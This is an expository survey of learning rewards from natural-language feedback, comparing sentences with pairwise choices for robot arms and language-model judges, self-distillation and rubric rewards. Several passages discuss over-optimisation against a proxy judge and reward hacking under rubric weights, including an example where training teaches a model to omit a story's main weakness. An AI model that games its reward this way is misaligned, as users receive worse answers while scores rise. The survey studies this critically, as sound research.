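On held-out trajectories and sentences, the sentence pointed in the right direction 84.9% of the time in Robosuite and 82.9% in Meta-World, compared with 50% for guessing. Training only the trajectory network and leaving the language model unchanged lowered accuracy to 76.3% and 73.4%. This test is fairly easy to pass, because if the faster trajectories also tended to be higher, a learner that couldn't distinguish speed from height would still often get the direction right.

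Each simulated person had a weight for every feature and knew the best trajectory under those weights. For each feature, the simulation multiplied the weight by the gap between the best trajectory and the one shown. The larger the product, the more likely the person was to mention that feature. For example, if someone gives speed a weight of 1 and distance a weight of 3, the best trajectory has a speed of 0.6 and a distance of 0.9, and the one shown has 0.5 and 0.2, then the products are 0.1 and 2.1. That person mentions distance 88% of the time. The simulation then picks a random sentence about the chosen feature.

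For comparison feedback, the simulated people chose between two random trajectories according to the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers measured how closely the learned reward function matched the true choice probabilities, and the true reward of the trajectory it ranked highest. Language feedback improved both measures faster in both simulators.

In the 2025 simulations, the learner that used comparisons kept getting better at predicting choices while its top-ranked trajectory got worse. Hirota and colleagues suggest that the learner was fitting typical trajectories at the expense of the best ones. This matters for robustness because a robot that optimises its reward function acts only on the top of the ranking. But the learner ranked only 45 test trajectories in one simulator and 32 in the other, so a small change in the learned rewards could change which one came first.

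These simulated people never misunderstand their own reasons, and they always talk about features that the robot has learned. The simulated choices are idealised too. In a separate robot study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short clips and could see each clip's true score. The paper describes a kind of comparison in which most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. A simulated person who follows the true reward would rarely make that choice.

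### Ten people and a spoon

For the real arm, the researchers recorded 321 trajectories that varied in speed, distance from the pan and how well the arm picked up the spoon. They trained the shared space on these trajectories and 496 sentences about the same three features. They recorded another 32 trajectories for the studies.

In the first study, participants watched a poor trajectory and made as many as ten remarks, and the robot searched for a better trajectory after each remark. Participants gave the experience good ratings, but some took much longer than others to be satisfied. Yang and colleagues suspect that the set of 32 trajectories didn't include the movement some people wanted.

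The second study compared the two kinds of feedback. Each participant answered 20 queries by typing and 20 by choosing, and half of them typed first. After every five queries, they watched the trajectory that the learned reward function ranked highest and rated it from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Sentences | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average survey score | 23.9% higher | baseline |
| Time per query | 11.3% less | baseline |
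| Called the method time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Called it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Called it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The survey asked how quickly the robot adapted, whether participants noticed it learning, and how its learning affected their experience and trust, so the score measures their impression of the robot more than the quality of the objective it learned. The trajectory ratings are better evidence of that quality. Over the whole session, they were significantly higher for sentences than for comparisons (p < 0.05), despite the dip between the fifth and tenth queries. If the dip occurred because participants rated early trajectories leniently, one reason for the leniency may be that by the fifth query they had watched only five trajectories with the language method, compared with ten with comparisons.

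Participants also knew which method they had just used. Someone who has told the robot to keep away from the pan may rate the next trajectory generously because it seems to respond to her instruction. To address this, the researchers could have shown each participant the final trajectories from both methods without labels. Having other people rate the trajectories wouldn't solve the problem, since they might want something different.

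### How fair the contest was

The largest weakness is that the robot drew both trajectories in each comparison at random, which means many pairs would have revealed little about what the person wanted. Several years earlier, Bıyık, who worked on both kitchen papers, had helped develop a method for choosing comparisons by information gain, but neither paper tested that method against sentences.

A rough calculation suggests that comparisons could have done better. A learner needs 5 bits to find a person's favourite among 32 equally likely trajectories. If the person picks the worse option 12% of the time, a well-chosen comparison carries up to 0.47 bits, so 20 comparisons could supply about 9 bits. The limit of one bit per comparison therefore doesn't explain why comparisons did worse. Random pairs and a learner that made poor use of the answers are more likely causes.

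A better interface can also make comparisons much more useful, without adding any sentences. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts used two interfaces for 21 minutes each, one for comparing groups of behaviours and a standard one for comparing pairs. The agents' average reward was 60.9% higher with the group interface, which did better in seven of the ten sessions, though the experts found the pairwise interface easier to use. This figure can't be compared with the gains from language because the tasks and measures differ too much.

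The instructions may also have helped the language method. Hirota and colleagues told participants to make sure the robot picked up the spoon and avoided the pan, and let them choose only the speed. Participants were given examples of what to type: "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon". These examples match the three features in the training data exactly. The study shows that a robot can learn from such remarks, but people using their own words might have said things it couldn't interpret. The same ten people had also just completed the first study, which used only language. Alternating the order of the two methods afterwards doesn't remove this extra practice, which Hirota and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the results.

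The test was fairer if both methods used the same learned space, because 20 answers would have been far too few for a comparison learner working from raw camera images. Neither paper states this outright, but the formula for scoring the results applies every learned reward function to the trajectory lists from the shared space, which suggests that both methods used it. If so, both learners benefited from the training sentences, though the space still suited language better because the researchers had trained it so that directions in it corresponded to sentences.

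The 11.3% saving in time does not account for that training. The researchers had to record hundreds of trajectories, define features and generate matching sentences before anyone could give the robot feedback in language. They do this work once and can then serve many users, but only for objects that appeared in the training data. *ROSETTA* instead uses large pretrained models to interpret free-form remarks and write the reward function as computer code.

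Each training sentence also described only one feature. A remark such as "go faster but stay away from the pan" combines two, and "be careful around that stove" doesn't name any. Hirota and colleagues leave both kinds of remark to future work.

The study had ten participants, most of them young and experienced with machine learning, so it supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that a robot can learn more from 20 remarks than from 20 choices between random pairs if it already understands the features people are likely to mention.

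### Choosing which movement to show

A learner can also choose which trajectory to show for comment. Suppose the robot has to work out whether its user is Maya or Tom. If it shows a fast trajectory close to the stove, Maya will probably say "slower" and Tom "farther away", so the robot can tell them apart from one comment. If it shows a slow trajectory close to the stove, Tom would complain but Maya would say little.

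Hirota and colleagues choose trajectories by information gain, which requires a prediction of what each possible person would say. They assume that the probability of a sentence is proportional to

ψ · (φ* − φ)

where φ is the trajectory shown and φ* is the best one under that person's reward function. A sentence is therefore likely if it points from what she saw towards what she wants. The formula only makes sense for sentences that point at least partly in that direction, since others would get a negative probability. It also assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, although the final reward function is a neural network.

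In simulation, the robot learned faster when it chose which trajectories to show than when it showed random ones. The third user study tested this with ten new people, all of whom commented in words. The average survey score was 8.31% higher for chosen trajectories, but the difference in trajectory ratings wasn't statistically significant. The robot in this study showed 20 of only 32 trajectories, so a random selection already covered most of the set, whereas the simulations had hundreds of trajectories and 50 queries.

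### Giving a reason with each choice

Some newer methods combine both kinds of feedback. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) uses a language model to estimate which preferences are likely given what a person has said and chosen. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) study what a reason adds to a choice. Bıyık co-wrote the second paper, so it isn't fully independent of the kitchen work.

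The researchers built simulated tasks in which a robot arm should handle the larger of two cubes. Each choice came with a reason, "because the cube is larger". Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, so a learner could predict every choice from colour alone. They then swapped the colours.

Their method splits a trajectory's list of numbers into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder:

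φ_reason = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) × ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Here ψ represents the reason and |ψ| is its length. Training pushes the learner to explain the choice with φ_reason. In the strict version, it also pushes the learner to give φ_rest the same reward in both trajectories. Colour can then influence the reward only if the learner confuses it with size.

Reasons made little difference while the colours stayed the same. The table compares the strict version's average accuracy after the swap with that of a learner that used the same choices without reasons.

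| What the learner saw | Tasks | Choices only | Choices with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the scene | 2 | 71% | 88% |
| Measurements of the scene | 4 | 86% | 88% |
| Camera images | 2 | 42% | 85% |
| Camera images | 4 | 71% | 99% |

The larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, so training on several tasks already gave the learner some evidence that colour didn't matter. With four tasks and direct measurements, that evidence was nearly enough on its own, so the reasons added little. The reasons helped most when the learner used images, where colour is easy to detect. People wouldn't have to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of them, accuracy on one picking task was 78%, compared with 54% for the standard method.

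These results support the argument that a sentence can identify the cause of a choice when the options leave it unclear. They don't show whether people can state that cause accurately, because a program wrote the reasons and always gave the true one. A false reason could do more harm here than in ordinary preference learning, since the method discourages the learner from using any other explanation. If someone said she chose a cube for its colour when she had actually chosen it for its size, the method would make the learner more likely to credit the wrong feature, which is the error it is meant to prevent.

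### Naming the question, then choosing

The toughest test with real robots still uses choices rather than sentences. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people compared two recordings on several named qualities, such as speed or hygiene, instead of choosing the better one overall. A single reward model takes the name of a quality as input and learns a separate score for each quality. The robot then learns to produce movements with a requested score on every quality.

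The researchers compared this with overall choices on four tasks, using 20 attempts per method on each.

| Task | Choices on named qualities | Overall choices |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% |
| Putting toast on a plate | 70% | 10% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% |
| Average | 75% | 34% |

Both methods had about the same number of labels, except for folding shorts, where matching them would have cost too much. The annotators still spent more time on overall choices for that task. An overall choice can be hard to make. In one recording of the toast task, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Labels on named qualities were about 1.85 times faster to collect, because people watched each pair once and answered several questions about it.

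The bowl task was nearly impossible for the method with overall choices, because a robot can't infer from a general preference which bowl the user will request next. Without that task, the averages are still far apart, at 73% and 39%.

Words had a smaller role in this experiment than the method's name suggests. Annotators made every judgement by choosing between two recordings. The researchers fixed the qualities in advance for three of the four tasks. In the toast task, annotators wrote their own, using 41 different labels that the researchers grouped into six topics.

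The gain also depended on how the robot used the scores, so naming the qualities doesn't guarantee a better robot. In a simulated task with two objects, a variant that averaged the scores into one reward and trained the robot by a different rule succeeded 18% of the time. The success rate was 79% with overall choices and 84% with the full method, a difference within the margin of error.

In terms of the kitchen formula, the method learns the features but not the weights. It can learn which trajectory is faster and which is safer, but not how much speed someone would give up for safety. Whoever runs the robot has to request a score for each quality. Users can therefore change their minds without retraining, but they have to decide the trade-off themselves, whereas an overall choice between trajectories would have revealed it.

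Language can also help by telling people what to look for. In some conditions of the user study in *Asking Smarter Questions*, participants read an explanation naming the feature the robot was unsure about, such as the laptop, before making ten choices. The explanation could stop them from overlooking that feature, but it might also lead them to give it more weight than they otherwise would.

### When choosing is exhausting

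The effort of giving feedback matters most for people who find it physically hard. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, worked with ten adults with paralysis, who watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. Each participant expressed preferences about the robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them in three ways: a questionnaire, comparisons between pairs of settings, and open comments in speech or text.

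Comments took an average of 6 minutes 16 seconds and ranged from 4 to 226 words. No one finished all 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, and at that rate the full set would have taken almost two hours. Participants reported a lower workload for comments than for comparisons on every scale.

This agrees with the kitchen study on effort, but the comparison method was again a weak baseline, since it asked about every pair instead of the most useful ones. The questionnaire is a more interesting alternative to comments, because it took only 4 minutes 10 seconds and participants found it about as easy as commenting. There were only three settings to adjust, so a form could list them all. Shankar and colleagues argue that open comments are better suited to robots with many abilities, because nobody has to write a new form for each ability.

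Language models then turned the comments into rules for the robot, using a framework from occupational therapy to infer the need behind each remark. For example, they might respond to "That scared me, it's too fast!" by slowing the robot's approach towards the user without slowing the whole task. Participants largely agreed that the rules suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and true to what the participants had said. But the researchers didn't compare these rules with settings learned from choices, because the comparison data were incomplete. Participants also rated the rules without seeing the robot follow them.

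## Training language models on written critiques

A language model can act on a critique of its own answer immediately, whereas a robot needs training before it can connect "farther from the stove" to a movement. But the effect of the critique ends with the conversation. Suppose an editor reads a chatbot's short story and writes, "The plot works, but the narrator explains the moral and the last line is a cliché." The model can fix that story, but it is harder to get it to write the next one better without a new critique.

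Researchers have tried three ways of doing this:

- Imitating revisions. The model rewrites its answer using the critique, then trains on the rewritten version as an example of a good answer.
- Training a judge. A second model learns from critiques how to assess answers, and the first model trains to score well with it.
- Self-distillation. The model trains to behave without the critique as it behaves after reading it.

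### Imitating the revised answer

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) developed a method of imitating revisions that they had first proposed in 2022. The method brought a version of GPT-3 to roughly human level at writing summaries when combined with simpler good-or-bad feedback. On its own, it worked better than training on summaries written by people, even though those summaries were better than the model's revisions. The researchers suggest that a model can imitate revisions more closely than human writing. In a simple test of removing particular words, only models with 175 billion parameters followed the feedback accurately. By 2026, researchers were using critiques to get good results with models of 8 billion parameters.

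A revision can fail to reflect the critique it was meant to address. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, for which more than 7,000 people critiqued chatbot answers and other people edited the answers to address the critiques. Early on, editors often ignored the critiques and changed what they themselves disliked. A model trained on the edits often copied the original answer unchanged. In both cases, training a model on the revision alone would give it no sign that the revision doesn't reflect the critique.

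### A judge that stands in for the expert

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how to train a model when an expert can judge answers well but has time for only a few. Reinforcement learning may use 100,000 answers or more, so most of them need a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the expert's judgement. Their proxy reward came from a judge made from the model they were training.

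Training against a proxy reward often helps at first, but past some point the judge's scores keep rising while the expert's opinion of the answers falls. Training beyond that point is called over-optimisation.

Neither task has a right answer that software could check. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Stronger models played the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each answer they saw, then gave the answer a score from 0 to 100.

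Training followed a cycle:

1. The model trains against the judge.
2. Training stops when the expert's scores start to fall, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. The expert critiques a sample of the model's latest answers.
4. The judge learns from the new critiques, and training resumes.

To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton also trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They report each method's result as a share of this gain, so a 31-point gain on stories would count as about 80%.

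The judge learned from critiques in one of two ways. In the version that required fewer resources, a strong model turned about ten critiqued answers into detailed grading instructions for the judge. In the other, fine-tuning changed the judge's parameters so that it reproduced the expert's critiques and scores. The table compares how many answers the expert had to assess for these methods and for training directly on the expert's scores.

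| How the judge learned | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No critiques, only the expert's grading prompt | 8% of the gap | 39% of the gap |
| Grading instructions based on critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a smaller set of critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a larger set of critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

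Better grading instructions helped the judge with stories but made little difference with plans. Fine-tuning worked on both tasks but needed many critiques. The smallest run on stories began with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each round. If a human expert spent ten minutes on each, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours.

The timing of the critiques mattered more than the choice of answers to critique. When Ye and Benton restarted training on stories from the beginning, using the judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap. Using the judge from the first round, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained model's stories, did not. This fits the early experiment with Pong, where collecting comparisons throughout training also helped. But having the expert critique answers that were difficult for the judge was no better than choosing answers at random, at least when the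 critiques went into the judge's instructions.

### Critiques or scores

The most important result for choosing between kinds of feedback is that a judge trained on the expert's critiques and scores together was much more robust than one trained only on the scores. Ye and Benton gave the scores-only judge as many expert samples as their largest critique-trained judge for stories, but over-optimisation still began within 200 training steps in every round. With the judge trained on both, they could train for 800 steps between updates.

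They also trained a judge on critiques without scores. They showed it a story and the expert's critique, had it write its own assessment and score, and then trained it to give the same assessment without seeing the critique. This closed about 80% of the gap, the same as when the judge also saw the expert's scores, so the scores added nothing measurable on this task.

One possible explanation is that a score of 62 doesn't show whether the expert disliked the cliché or the plot. A judge trained only on scores may credit the wrong feature, and a model in training will then produce more of it. But the judge trained on critiques also wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the other produced a number directly. Some of the difference in robustness may come from that extra step.

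Ye and Benton also looked for a way to predict over-optimisation. For a small training step, they derived the approximation

change in expert's average score ≈ η × average of (expert's score × judge's advantage)

Here η is the step size, and the judge's advantage is how much higher it scores an answer than other answers to the same prompt. The result is positive if the judge and the expert tend to agree about which answers are better. Judges that agreed more with the expert usually produced better results. But the approximation often predicted improvement while the expert's scores were falling, perhaps because stories sometimes suddenly became incoherent or far too long. So agreement on existing answers is not enough to show that a judge is safe to optimise, just as accurate predictions of recorded choices did not guarantee a good feeding robot.

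No human expert took part in the study, and the same model wrote the critiques and measured success, so the results show how well a judge can learn one model's standards. The model wrote each critique first and then based its score on that critique. A person may instead reach a verdict first and then think of plausible reasons, which could make the critiques less informative. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, and runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes gave considerably different results.

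The experiment also compared critiques with numerical scores, not pairwise choices. Christiano and colleagues found that people's choices were more consistent than their scores, so a judge trained on choices might have performed better than the one trained on scores.

### When people write the critiques

For HelpSteer3, Nvidia collected human critiques and human choices for the same answers, so the two can be compared. Three to five people each wrote a critique of 50 to 250 words for every answer, and the researchers kept the three critiques whose overall verdicts agreed most.

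Many of the same researchers used the data in *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They had a language model turn each critique into criteria with yes-or-no answers. For example, a critique that praises a program but complains about missing explanations becomes "correct: yes" and "includes comments: no". The judge learned to predict whether an answer met a given criterion. Its reward is

R = log P(yes) − log P(no)

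For comparison, the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry judge on people's choices between the same answers. They then tested both judges on two tasks that involve picking the best of several answers.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on choices | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Trained on critiques, with a criterion suited to each type of question | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Trained on critiques, always using "accuracy of information" | 81.9% | 70.9% |

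The judge trained on critiques did better on both tests, but part of its advantage came from the criteria it was given. When it was given the same criterion for every question, its lead fell from 5.1 points to 3.4 on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. Being able to name a criterion is a benefit of the method, but someone has to know which criterion matters.

The researchers then used these methods to train a chatbot. On Arena Hard v2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult requests, the chatbot's score rose from 44.0 to 55.6 after training with a judge based on critiques, and to 47.5 after training with the judge based on choices. In this experiment, however, only the critique-based judge reasoned in writing before each verdict.

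The method extracted about 1.2 million criteria from what people wrote and kept about 100,000, mainly because it required all the critics of an answer to mention something similar. This rule removes mistakes, and a looser version that kept more data produced a worse judge. But the rule also removes anything that only one person noticed or cared about. The researchers also dropped criteria that an answer only partially met, partly because annotators may mean different things by words like "slightly".

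None of these comparisons accounts for effort. Writing a 50-word critique takes longer than recording a choice, and each pair of answers had several critiques. The results show that critiques can add useful information to a set of answers, but not that an hour spent writing critiques is more useful than an hour spent choosing.

### Right choice, wrong reason

Ye and Benton's ablation did not show whether critiques help because of what they contain or because they teach the judge to reason in writing. A judge can also learn to reason from choices alone. It writes an assessment, picks an answer and earns a reward if a person made the same choice. But a guess is right half the time, so the judge can earn the reward even when its assessment is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give the example of two answers about the French Revolution.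 A judge called both factually correct and preferred one for its structure, while the human critic preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

The Alibaba researchers found that models often make the correct choice but give reasons that don't match the main points of the human critique. This happened in 26% of the correct choices made by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and 44% of those made by one small judge trained on choices. A mismatch isn't always the model's mistake, since people's stated reasons can be wrong too, but these rates show that a correct choice is weak evidence of a sound reason.

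They therefore gave the judge an extra reward for matching the human critique:

- −1 for an answer in the wrong format
- 0 for the wrong choice
- 1 for the right choice, plus λ if its reasons also match

Since most comparisons in their training data had no critique, the researchers trained another model to predict this extra reward. The resulting judge averaged 63.4% accuracy over seven tests, compared with 61.6% when trained on choices alone. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores it lists.) When the researchers used each judge to train a chatbot, AI judges preferred the chatbot trained with critiques in 52% of comparisons and the one trained without them in 39%. The rest were ties.

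*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from this method on its own dataset of 60,000 pairs of answers, each labeled with the better answer. People wrote critiques for 12,000 of the pairs. Compared with training on the labels alone, the method raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 66.3% with one model and lowered it from 67.4% to 67.2% with another.

Their own method extracts more from each critique. It turns the critique into a checklist of points that a good assessment should mention, then learns to write checklists for comparisons that have no critique. If an assessment covers m points correctly, omits u and gets e wrong, its score is

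2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An assessment that gets three of five points right and omits the other two scores 0.75. If it gets one of those two wrong instead of omitting it, it scores 0.67. When all the judge's attempts at a comparison fail, the method also uses the checklist to guide another attempt. Average accuracy rose to 69.2% and 70.3%, about three points higher than with training on the labels alone. Accuracy also rose as the researchers increased the number of critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping the same 60,000 labels, which suggests that the critiques contributed to the improvement.

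The labels also mattered, because they helped to show which of the critiques' suggestions were useful. While the judge trained, the checklist writer kept learning from the labels which checklists separated correct verdicts from wrong ones. When Li and colleagues removed this step for the second model, accuracy averaged 66.7%, slightly lower than with training on the labels alone.

Most of these tests measure how well a judge predicts which answer people prefer. That standard favours comparison feedback, so even a gain of two or three points from critiques is notable.

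### Learning from what the model would have done

A language model often behaves better when given a critique. Self-distillation relies on this and doesn't need a separate judge.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. In one of their examples, someone asks for a short program that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes one, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The method then goes back over the original program one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and calculates

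signal = log (P(token after reading the feedback) / P(token before reading it))

Suppose the model gives the "+ 1" that makes the program include n a probability of 0.9 before reading the feedback and 0.3 after. The signal is log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1, so training makes "+ 1" less likely. The signal is close to zero for the rest of the program, which the feedback doesn't affect. An ordinary pass-or-fail reward would apply the same signal to every token.

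The main test used programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages and failed test cases as feedback. The trained model solved 48.8% of them, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, a standard method that used only pass-or-fail results. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. A model trained to imitate its own successful revisions solved 42.7% and lost more of its other abilities.

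Written feedback accounted for only part of this gain. When another of the model's attempts at the same problem had succeeded, SDPO also gave the model that solution. In a shorter run, the model scored 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful solutions alone and 48.3% with both. SDPO also scored higher than GRPO (70.2% to 66.6%) on science and tool-use tasks that had no written feedback. The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback, so it helped larger models more and did worse than GRPO with one very small model.

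Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used critiques written by a large language model to train a much smaller one. In their self-distillation method, the small model revises its answer after reading the critique, then learns to produce the revision on its first attempt. Each revision counts in proportion to

score of the revision − average score of first attempts

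If 25% of first attempts are right, a correct revision counts for +0.75 and a wrong one for −0.25. Comparing revisions with one another would not work as well, because if the critiques were so helpful that every revision was right, the differences between them would be zero and the model would learn nothing. In the other method, the model also learns to predict the critique.

| Task | Scores alone | Learning from revisions | Learning to predict critiques |
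|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Finding the shortest path | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing (LitBench), out of 10 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Other writing (WritingBench), out of 10 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

These results are for first attempts, made without a critique. Letting the model read critiques during ordinary reinforcement learning usually improved its revisions but not its first attempts. Replacing each critique with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect also worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, and its critiques may have passed on knowledge about how to solve the problems, which a human critic who knows only what she likes couldn't supply.

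### Feedback about correctness and feedback about values

Most of the evidence for self-distillation comes from tasks like programming, where feedback such as an error message concerns correctness. A programming problem has a right answer regardless of the error message, and a test can confirm that the model has found it. If the message is misleading, the program will still fail and the model can try something else.

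A critique of a story concerns values and is part of the evidence for what counts as a good story, so no separate test can expose a bad critique. If an editor blames the last line when the real problem is the pacing, the model can follow her advice perfectly and still write stories she doesn't like. The writing tasks in Song and colleagues' study come closest to this situation, but language models provided both the critiques and the scores. Those results show that a model can learn to satisfy an AI critic, as Ye and Benton also found.

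Feedback about values also may not apply to every user. In SDPO's programming example, the user asked for all the numbers from 1 to n, which most people would take to include n. The model could learn from "Don't include n" what this user wanted, but if it learned that as a general rule, it would give most other users the wrong program.

### Remarks in ordinary conversations

Chatbot users often give written feedback without being asked. They point out mistakes, rephrase a request or say thank you. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports 101 such remarks in 300 conversations that the researchers read by hand, and more than 170,000 that their software extracted from a million conversations. The software found about half as many per conversation, so it may have missed many. Training a model on the extracted remarks made it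 match human preferences better.

Other researchers have had less success. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of a user's remark improves training more than knowing only whether the user was pleased or displeased. It did on a set of short questions, but not on longer and more complex ones. They concluded that such remarks reveal a lot about users but are a noisy source for training.

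Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the AI judges researchers use to measure improvement are partly at fault. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a language model insert errors. In one example, a command that should delete only inactive users from a database deletes every user. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's remark. The table gives the share of errors the models fixed.

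| What the remark said | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| No remark | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each increase in detail helped, as the theory of rich feedback predicts. In cases where the larger model fixed the error only when it had the full remark, a strong AI judge preferred the corrected answer to the faulty one just 54.6% of the time. Judges tended to miss the same errors that models could not find without help. The revisions made without a remark also contained more style changes, which may have led the judge to favor them.

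The evidence from real conversations is weaker. When the models saw the user's remark, the share of revisions that addressed it rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. A model that has read a remark will naturally address it more often, so this increase doesn't prove that the answers improved overall. Human checks agreed well with the automatic measure on the inserted errors (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). When only the revision written with the remark addressed it, the AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Some of the verdicts against that revision may have been right, because an answer can fix what the user complained about and get worse in other ways.

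Several of the chatbot comparisons above relied on AI judges, and such tests may understate the value of human critiques if the judges often miss improvements made in response to a user's remark. Replacing these judges with people would not easily solve the problem, because the researchers' annotators also struggled to compare long technical answers in detail.

Even an accurate remark may be unsuitable for training a model that serves everyone. The researchers used a language model to classify real remarks by whether they should apply to every user who asks the same question, and only 47.9% did. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the classifications checked. In one example of a remark that shouldn't apply to everyone, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. That remark is good evidence about what this user wants, but a developer who trains a single model on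 it would teach the model to give vegan recipes to other users who ask for pasta.

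## Turning remarks into objectives for capable systems

Suppose a writer shows a chatbot her short story, reads its comments and replies, "Don't be so blunt." She is reacting to one set of comments, but a developer may want the remark to affect later conversations too. It can become a standing objective in at least four forms:

- A reward term. Training subtracts points for bluntness, as in R = usefulness − w × bluntness. Someone has to choose the weight w and find a way to measure bluntness.
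- A rubric item. "The comments are blunt" joins the list of criteria for requests like hers, and a judge model marks whether it is true of each answer.
- A written principle. A constitution gains the line "Choose the response that is less blunt", and a model uses it to criticise its own answers and choose between them.
- A stored preference. The chatbot saves a note such as "prefers gentle feedback", and software shows the model this note in every later conversation with her.

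A remark turned into a reward term, rubric item or principle changes the model for every user, while one stored as a preference affects only the person who wrote it. Either way, something has to determine how much gentleness matters compared with everything else she wants.

The rubric shows this most clearly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion a weight, which is negative for anything undesirable, and calculate

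R = (weights of good criteria met + sizes of the weights of bad criteria avoided) / (sizes of all the weights)

Suppose comments get 5 points for identifying the story's main weakness and 3 for suggesting a fix, bluntness has a weight of −2, and totals are rescaled so that the lowest possible is 0 and the highest is 1. Blunt comments that identify the weakness and suggest a fix score 0.8, while gentle comments that only suggest a fix score 0.5. If the weight on bluntness is −9, the scores become 0.47 and 0.71, and training teaches the model not to mention the weakness. The writer's remark doesn't give this weight, but a choice between the two sets of comments would be evidence about it.

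### Where a remark applies

The writer probably doesn't want gentle wording when she asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied feedback that should apply only in some contexts, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They wrote 50 such remarks, had GPT-4 write another 50, and used them to adjust Mistral 7B, a small open model.

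Their method, C3PO, works out the scope of a remark before training:

1. GPT-4 lists kinds of request to which the remark could apply. It then writes requests where it does apply, and near misses that look related but shouldn't get a different answer. For "don't be so blunt", a near miss might be "How do I sharpen a blunt knife?"
2. The model answers all these requests, along with some unrelated ones. Where the remark applies, it also writes a revised answer.
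3. Training teaches the model to favour the revised answers where the remark applies and to keep giving its original answers everywhere else.

The loss has a part for each kind of request:

loss = preference loss (remark applies) + λ₁ × imitation loss (unrelated requests) + λ₂ × imitation loss (near misses)

The preference loss is a form of the Bradley–Terry loss, with the revised answer as the winner and the original as the loser. The kitchen robot similarly treated a remark as a choice of an imagined trajectory over the one shown. The two imitation losses, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, limit the remark's scope.

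The first score in the table measures how much better the new answers followed the remark than the original answers did, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much answers changed where the remark didn't apply, and should be close to 0.

| Method | Where the remark applied | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Remark in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
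| Imitating revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitating revised answers, and original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference loss alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

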